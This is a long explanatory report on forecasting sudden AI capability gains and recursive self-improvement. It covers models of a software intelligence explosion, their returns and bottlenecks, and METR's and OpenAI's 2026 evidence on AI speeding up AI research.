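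Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny transformers with different random seeds on an artificial language and tried to forecast when each would learn *induction*. A model that has learned induction predicts B after A if it has already seen A followed by B. A simpler skill, looking back at the previous word, usually develops first. Howe predicted that induction would follow about 975 steps, or roughly 15% of the training time, after this simpler skill reached a fixed strength.

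The precursor appeared in the 30 models in almost exactly the order in which they learned induction. Ranking the models by training loss was equally accurate, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the change was already under way. Howe then fixed his rule in advance and tested it on two new setups with ten models each. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten models in the first setup and nine of the ten in the second.

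Howe also looked for situations in which the rule would fail. He designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful in itself, and trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Combining the precursor with an early trace of copying behaviour removed the false alarms, but choosing such a combination requires understanding the skill fairly well.

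His paper is a single-author preprint on very small models and skills whose inner workings researchers already knew. It shows that an abrupt gain can be predictable, but it doesn't provide a way to predict abilities that researchers haven't thought of, and a claim about human-level intelligence would involve many of those.

### Gaps between releases, hidden models and the limits of a test

Outsiders see AI systems improve only when companies release new products. If a company's models improve steadily but it releases one only every six months, each release will look like a leap. Comparing models from different companies can make progress look even faster. In July 2026, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly quadrupled in 15 days, but the two models behind those scores came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been developing them in parallel for much longer.

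Companies also use some models internally before the public can, or never release them. This hides the intermediate stages, so gradual improvement can look abrupt from outside. It also affects the trend that Anthropic reports for its own models. Secrecy can also hide a real jump inside a company, since outsiders might not learn about it until other models had partly caught up.

How fast AI seems to be progressing can depend on how progress is measured, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Anthropic's own index of capabilities suggested six months of progress in two months, or in three counting an expected delay before full release. Outside estimates of the model's score on a similar index from Epoch AI put it roughly on the existing trend. Todd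 thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors or an unusually large training run, and that one model was too little evidence of a lasting acceleration.

Every benchmark also has a lowest score, its *floor*, and a highest score, its *ceiling*. A model at the floor can improve a great deal without gaining a point, as the small GPT-3 models did at arithmetic. Models that reach the ceiling all get the same score, even if some are better than others. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 40-hour tasks about half the time, but the longest task in METR's test took people only 30 hours. If a test's questions are all about equally difficult, a modest improvement can take a model from the floor to the ceiling.

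ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates gains in a similar way because it squares its efficiency scores. A system that goes from a tenth of human efficiency to matching people raises its score a hundredfold. The tenfold gain in efficiency is still large, but it better reflects how much the system has changed.

### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts, which estimated how long game programs took to pass through the human range, has also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It measures a jump's size in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record has been rising by two units a year and a new invention puts it 100 units above the trend, the invention is a 50-year discontinuity. For a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year, the calculation uses doublings instead of units.

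By 2020, the group had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century's worth of progress to at least one of them. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship. The first nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per pound than any earlier explosive. In 1987, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors.

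These cases show that technology doesn't always advance smoothly, but they don't give a simple probability of a jump in AI. The researchers deliberately looked for trends in which a jump seemed likely, so ten events in 37 trends overstates how often jumps occur in technology generally. A yearly rate would also have to account for how long each trend lasted, and some cover centuries.

Another difficulty is that a jump measured in years looks larger when the earlier trend was slow. Explosives had improved little for centuries, so one breakthrough could equal thousands of years of progress. If a quantity doubles every year, a century of progress means multiplying it by about 10³⁰. Even a discovery that made the ten-minute training run possible would count as only about nine years of progress at the common estimate. AI could therefore change dramatically without a jump as large as the ten in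 the survey.

The survey also doesn't measure how long the work behind each jump took. Shipbuilders spent about four years on the *Great Eastern* before its launch, and the first nuclear weapons required a huge wartime project. The superconductor is a closer parallel to a sudden algorithmic discovery, since one new material broke the record without a large construction project. But the record was for a single physical property, and engineers still had to learn how to turn a brittle ceramic into useful wire.

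## Could a system that improves itself compress years of progress into minutes?

An AI that did all of its own research could plausibly compress several years of progress into one year, and perhaps into a few months. Compressing them into minutes is a much stronger claim, because each round of improvement involves experiments and usually training, which would also have to fit into those minutes. The usual equations for self-improvement leave out the time these steps take, because in them every small gain takes effect immediately.

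### From Good's argument to a rate of growth

Good's argument of 1965 leaves open how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent on improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for a given improvement. As long as people do the research, the effort grows slowly. After a point that Bostrom called the *crossover*, most of the effort comes from the system itself, and every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant from then on, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the effort, intelligence grows only by a constant amount each year.

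Bostrom's ratio doesn't give the size of either quantity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had described what was missing as the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, or how much extra thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He sketched three possibilities.

In the first scenario, which he called a fizzle, useful gains require exponentially more searching. A system that invests a million units of work gains only the natural logarithm of a million, about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 hardly changes the next result. In the second, AI systems gradually take over the work of scientists and engineers, and economic growth speeds up without a sudden break. In the third, the machine enlarges its own "brain", runs it faster and rewrites its basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their own brains, and the returns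 are large enough for an explosion.

Yudkowsky also returned to his nuclear comparison, using figures from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, from decaying fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same multiplication on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback process therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much growth it produces. Most later work on AI has concentrated on the amount of growth per cycle.

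### Two worked cases

Recent models usually track software efficiency, S, instead of intelligence. S is the amount of AI research work that a fixed stock of chips can do. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also considers feedback through better chips and more chip factories, but those loops are slower because chips and factories take time to build.

Suppose that AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research work, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^a. If two teams achieve exactly twice as much as one, *a* is 1. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work or compete for chips. Each doubling of S also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^b. Together these give:

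**growth rate of S = c × S^a ÷ S^b = c × S^(a − b)**

The constant *c* sets the initial pace. Like Bostrom's ratio, the equation divides effort by difficulty, but it gives the percentage growth rate. If *a* is greater than *b*, each doubling takes 2^−(a − b) times as long as the last. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, and if *b* is greater, progress slows.

The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes three months.

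| Doublings completed | Total gain in efficiency | Next doubling if a − b = 0.2 | Next doubling if a − b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 32× | 46 days | 3 days |
| 10 | 1,000× | 23 days | 2 hours |
| 14 | 16,000× | 13 days | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 1 million× | 6 days | 8 seconds |
| 68 | 3 × 10²⁰× | 11 minutes | under a trillionth of a second |

If the difference is 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and it takes about 68 doublings before one lasts ten minutes. If the difference is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and about 14 are enough. Shortening the first doubling from three months to one would only reduce the count in the slower case from about 68 to about 60.

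The early doublings take up most of the time. The doubling time falls to ten minutes after about 23 months in the first case and six months in the second. Later doublings are so short that even an infinite number of them would add almost nothing to these totals.

Taken literally, the equation therefore predicts infinite efficiency on a definite date, which is impossible on a finite number of chips. People who use such models expect the equation to hold for a while and then fail as software approaches some limit. That limit matters much more in the slower case, where efficiency must rise by about 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before doublings take ten minutes, compared with only four in the faster case.

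But a difference of 1 is an extreme assumption. Under the usual definitions, *a* can't exceed 1, so a difference of 1 would mean that extra researchers never get in each other's way and that ideas never get harder to find.

### How large are the returns?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

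They explain this with imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so one AI takes two months, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks and progress speeds up. If it requires six, they need three months and progress slows down. If it requires four, the pace stays the same.

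Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The first six rows below come from Eth and Davidson, who drew mostly on analyses by Epoch AI. The last row is a later estimate that Tadepalli lists.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
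| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Language models | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) |

These numbers are shaky. The value of 4, for example, comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the roughly 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat it very cautiously. The image recognition figure measures training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on how efficiently they run once trained.

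Eth and Davidson first suggest that *r* is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power each year and an AI working on fixed hardware would not. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60% if AI has fully automated AI research, hardware stays fixed and society doesn't intervene.

Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

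In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a follow-up model to estimate how far the process could go. Their values of *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024 (median 8), and that efficiency can then rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a ceiling.

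In their simulations, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, which greatly reduces the acceleration. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. Even with the highest ceiling and no losses from researchers working in parallel, the time per doubling would shrink from three months to seven or eight weeks and then start to grow again. The equation allows ten-minute doublings, but only when all the values are favourable at once, for example when *r* starts at 3.6, the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude away and *a* is at least about 0.7.

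Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one year at about 20%, and into four months at about 10%. Much of the compression comes from the initial speed-up. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold increase in the pace of software research would produce four years of overall progress each year without any further acceleration.

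The ceiling is the least certain part. If the first AI able to do all AI research needed 10²⁸ FLOP of training, matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce that by about four orders of magnitude. The rest of the range depends largely on guesswork about what could be better than human learning. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its two authors accepted that it was fair to say the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

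Today's feedback does not yet seem strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up the strength of every route by which better algorithms lead to still better ones. They count acceleration as self-sustaining if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with no increase in staff or computing power. By their calibration, AI research must become at least 15% more productive with each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Engineers' reported gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, although the figure seems to be rising.

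### Waiting for experiments

A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* (σ) between the two. When σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. When σ is well above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

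Suppose that thinking and computing power have equal weight at the start, and that the amount of thinking then rises a millionfold while the computing power stays the same. Economists' standard formula gives very different results depending on σ:

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | almost 2× |
| 1 | 1,000× |
| 2 | 250,000× |

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. In the first, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the two can hardly substitute for each other (σ is about zero), so more thinking would make little difference without more chips.

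The two versions differ over what makes an experiment useful. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed, modest ability, better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But if they have to test ideas at close to full scale, each experiment takes up a large share of the chips however good the software is, and the number of experiments stays roughly constant.

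Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic that small experiments would be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. It could shift its efforts to improving prompts and harnesses, which takes little training.

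These replies are reasonable, but researchers limited to small experiments might have underrated the transformer, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that past researchers may have relied on the easy ideas that became available at each new scale. Researchers couldn't keep doing this if the scale stopped growing.

Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages, and they hope to settle the matter with randomised experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1. If σ is close to zero, their 60% figure is much too high.

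### Waiting for training

If every improved AI has to spend months training its successor from scratch, there can be only a few generations a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that an AI could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If efficiency improved 30-fold, for example, developers could make the run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. At 90%, they would fit into 20 months. Based on a separate model, Davidson suggests that retraining would make the time from automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times longer.

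This answers the objection fairly well if the claim is about months, but less well if it is about minutes, because runs can't keep getting shorter. With today's methods, delays between chips set a minimum of about ten hours for a very large run, and an AI that cut its training time by a quarter each time would reach that limit after about 17 runs. Better algorithms could reduce the amount of calculation needed. But cutting a 145-day run to ten minutes this way would use up about 14 doublings of efficiency, leaving none of them to improve the model.

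An AI might avoid full retraining by fine-tuning itself, rewriting its harness or modifying parts of its network. These changes are quick, but they mostly draw out abilities the model already has. Eth and Davidson also imagine a new kind of AI that researchers design explicitly instead of training. That would remove the need for retraining, but nobody has built a broadly capable system that way.

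### Do many weak researchers equal one strong one?

The growth equation represents AI research work as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak system can always replace a better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

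His model, published in October 2026, therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. People do whatever AI can't, and their number stays fixed. Even with unlimited AI work on the other tasks, research can speed up by at most:

**maximum speed-up = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

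Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. If every task is indispensable, σ is 0, and an AI that can do 95% of the tasks speeds up research at most 20-fold, because all the people can work on the remaining 5%. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 2,000-fold. Progress can therefore be very fast even if people still do some of the tasks, as long as they can do them quickly. Requiring a human to approve each change would rule out compressing years of progress into minutes.

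Greater capability isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to handle more work. Tadepalli finds that acceleration sustains itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. In that analysis, each has its own version of *r*, and the lower value determines the outcome.

He estimates capability from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a capability return of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency return is only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52).

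Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His estimates suggest that the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely bottleneck than the range of tasks they can do, although he began by worrying about weak researchers. Better data on how quickly the cost of running AI researchers is falling would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

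The capability figure may be too high, because it assumes that an AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon. An experienced scientist can decide in ten minutes which idea deserves a year of work, but a system that can write software for a full day might still choose badly. The model may also understate the effect of superhuman judgement, because it treats AI that is better than the best human at some task as merely more efficient. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

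### How long does one round take?

The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, with each small gain in S immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, each of which involves proposing a change, testing it, building the improved system and putting it to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the *generation time* and argues that earlier models neglected it.

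His main result is that if every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time the way it does in the continuous equation. Only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

For a truly vertical rise, the rounds of improvement must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, continuing in that pattern, the total time grows without limit, so the system can never complete infinitely many. When the rounds do shrink fast enough, even the same small gain in each one is sufficient.

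Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after. All the doublings, however many there are, finish within four years. The example works only because the time each doubling takes keeps shrinking toward zero.

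Ord also separates generation time from doubling time. A system that improves a thousandfold once a month has gone through ten doublings, an average of one every three days, but its users still wait a month for the next version. To average one doubling every ten minutes, a system whose rounds of improvement take ten hours would have to double 60 times per round. That is a gain of about 10¹⁸, more than the total improvement possible under Davidson and Houlden's highest ceiling. If a round takes ten minutes, one doubling per round is enough. A process that turns years of progress into minutes therefore needs rounds that last minutes, unless a single round produces all of the progress.

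Some rounds of self-improvement already take minutes or less. Ord notes that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while improving pretraining takes months and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. He expects the short rounds to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

He thinks growth would probably speed up at first, as AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential, and later level off near some limit. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

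### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so making a brain more powerful in isolation achieves little. In his view, exceptionally intelligent people rarely achieve exceptional things because their circumstances also limit what they can do, and most of what anyone can do depends on tools and knowledge that other people built up over centuries. He concluded that civilisation, rather than the individual mind, improves itself, and that it does so gradually.

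His other main argument was that science already builds on its own results without runaway progress. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had been roughly linear.

That judgement depends on how one measures progress. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky answered this kind of historical comparison by arguing that people could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. This is a good reason not to treat human history as a limit, but it doesn't show that an AI's returns would be high, and many of the estimates of *r* are close to 1.

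Chollet's point about surroundings is a stronger objection to a claim about minutes. A system that improves for ten minutes can learn only from what it computes or looks up in that time. It can't wait for cells to grow or for customers to react. This limit matters less for AI research, where a computer can run the experiments, so a narrower kind of explosion could still happen.

Ord calls the process in most of these models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the models measure how much work of a given kind the chips can do. He doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed at tasks where no program can grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising software for AI research, from the broad abilities that most work requires. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate sharply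 while the broad ones improve much more slowly.

### Assumptions for months and assumptions for minutes

Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training and software together have recently improved by roughly a factor of ten a year, so three years of progress is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If AI could do all AI research and the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take ten months at a constant pace. They would take just under six months if *a* − *b* were 0.2, and under three months if *r* were 3 and AI researchers could work in parallel without any loss of efficiency.

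All of these cases require that small experiments are informative enough, that training runs become moderately shorter and that no essential task stays slow, but none needs an exotic mechanism. Each condition is uncertain, but current knowledge doesn't make any of them unreasonable.

Fitting the same three years of progress into ten minutes would require a pace about 160,000 times today's. Davidson and Houlden expect progress averaged over a year to stay below 30 times today's pace without a fundamentally new approach to AI. A brief burst could exceed the yearly average, but only if several further conditions were met.

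The system would have to improve without long training runs, perhaps by rewriting its own weights or code directly. It would have to choose good changes mostly by reasoning rather than by experiment, because the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example can do only about 2 × 10²² FLOP in ten minutes. No person could check the results along the way. Even after the earlier gains that made such a pace possible, the software would still have to be at least a factor of 1,000 below its ceiling when the burst began.

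A system could avoid some of these conditions with a single discovery worth several years of progress, which it might install in minutes. But it would first have to find the discovery and confirm that it worked, and the change would have to work without retraining.

Even in the more favourable of the two worked cases, progress accelerates visibly for about six months before doublings take only ten minutes. That case also starts with an AI that can already do all AI research, so it doesn't apply to a system far below human level.

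## How much is AI speeding up its own development in 2026?

AI assistance has probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, though this estimate, from the nonprofit METR, is very uncertain. OpenAI's figures show AI agents doing far more research work in 2026, but its models' capabilities have risen only slightly faster than the earlier industry trend. People still direct the research at both companies.

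### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its models were improving faster and, if so, whether AI was the reason. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training methods, staff surveys, and figures on Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

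Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

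The main measurement is a trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had previously thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

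METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the obvious explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be improving roughly 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

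Besides training, Anthropic can also use more chips for the agents that write its code and run its experiments. This still counts as AI speeding up research, but in models of a software explosion, the amount of hardware is fixed. A speedup that comes from running many more agents therefore doesn't show that better software alone would keep it going.

### How sturdy is the factor of 1.9?

Lorica reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

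The 1.4 figure matters because a company that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than the field while it catches up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. It also warns that the AECI favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

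Including unreleased models also raises the estimate. The document that accompanied Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

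It is also possible that Anthropic's models made one large jump, most likely with Claude Mythos Preview, and then went on improving at a more ordinary pace. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds an extra 7 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise at about 25 points a year. Someone reading that slope would report a 1.7-fold acceleration, even though the underlying rate never changed.

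A commenter on the online forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The commenter accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no later acceleration. This is an informal reading of a few points on a published chart, but it is plausible. A single larger training run could cause a one-off jump, whereas feedback from AI research should keep the slope steeper afterwards.

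### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, and METR had kept the right to disclose both this and the removal itself.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of what might slow progress. In the public version, METR says only that it saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data. It adds that its view changed several times as more information arrived and that it isn't confident in the conclusion. The public version also omits the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

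Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions more fully in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

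His argument is reasonable, but outsiders can examine only the AECI trend, which is the part most sensitive to the choice of method. They have to trust METR about the rest, as METR itself acknowledges. Even people with access to the hidden evidence disagreed about how to interpret some of it.

Anthropic also uses a factor of two in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause.

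In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

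The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so publicly stating that the company was below the line gave a misleading impression of precision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

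### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal internal Slack polls, users of the company's best unreleased model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had given roughly half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

METR called these polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly and without much thought, and one person's speedup can be larger than the whole company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for chips to run the experiment.

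METR has also seen self-reports go wrong. In a trial it ran in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

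Controlled trials have also since become difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, that many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. The people who benefited most from AI were likely to stay away, so the measured benefit was too small. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long each task took. The early 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions, but it doesn't measure what the tools of late 2026 can do.

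In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that the polls may be roughly right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She reasons backwards from the doubled pace.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each supplied half of past progress, and only the methods have sped up. Methods must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because compute still adds 0.5 times the old overall rate and methods now add 1.5 times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times for the speedup in methods.

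Better methods, in turn, require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple formula gives:

**research output = √(researchers' work) × √(computing power for experiments)**

With the same computing power, doubling the output takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the work needed keeps rising. Cotra therefore roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers for late 2026, which she compares to giving each one ten days for every day that passes outside.

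The result depends heavily on her assumption that researchers' work and computing power matter equally. If researchers' work had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the output would take less than five times as much work. Her estimate also starts from METR's doubled pace, so it can't confirm that the pace has doubled. But it shows that a company could have much faster researchers and still improve its models only twice as fast.

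Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's claim that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Given that figure, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that a line of new code is as useful and concise as a line of old code, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

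### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, a second report with the same main title, estimates the share of tasks handed over by researchers that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

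For a rough estimate of the time saved, suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the average task takes about 2 hours 40 minutes. At 46%, it takes just under two hours, which is about 1.5 times as fast as working without an agent. The saving could be larger, since a failed attempt may still contain useful work, or smaller, since some mistakes escape a 20-minute check.

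The figures behind the average also differ widely between kinds of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and an article on a Russian technology site, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give more figures from the November report. Some rows below cover broad categories, and others cover single tasks.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents alone |
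|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
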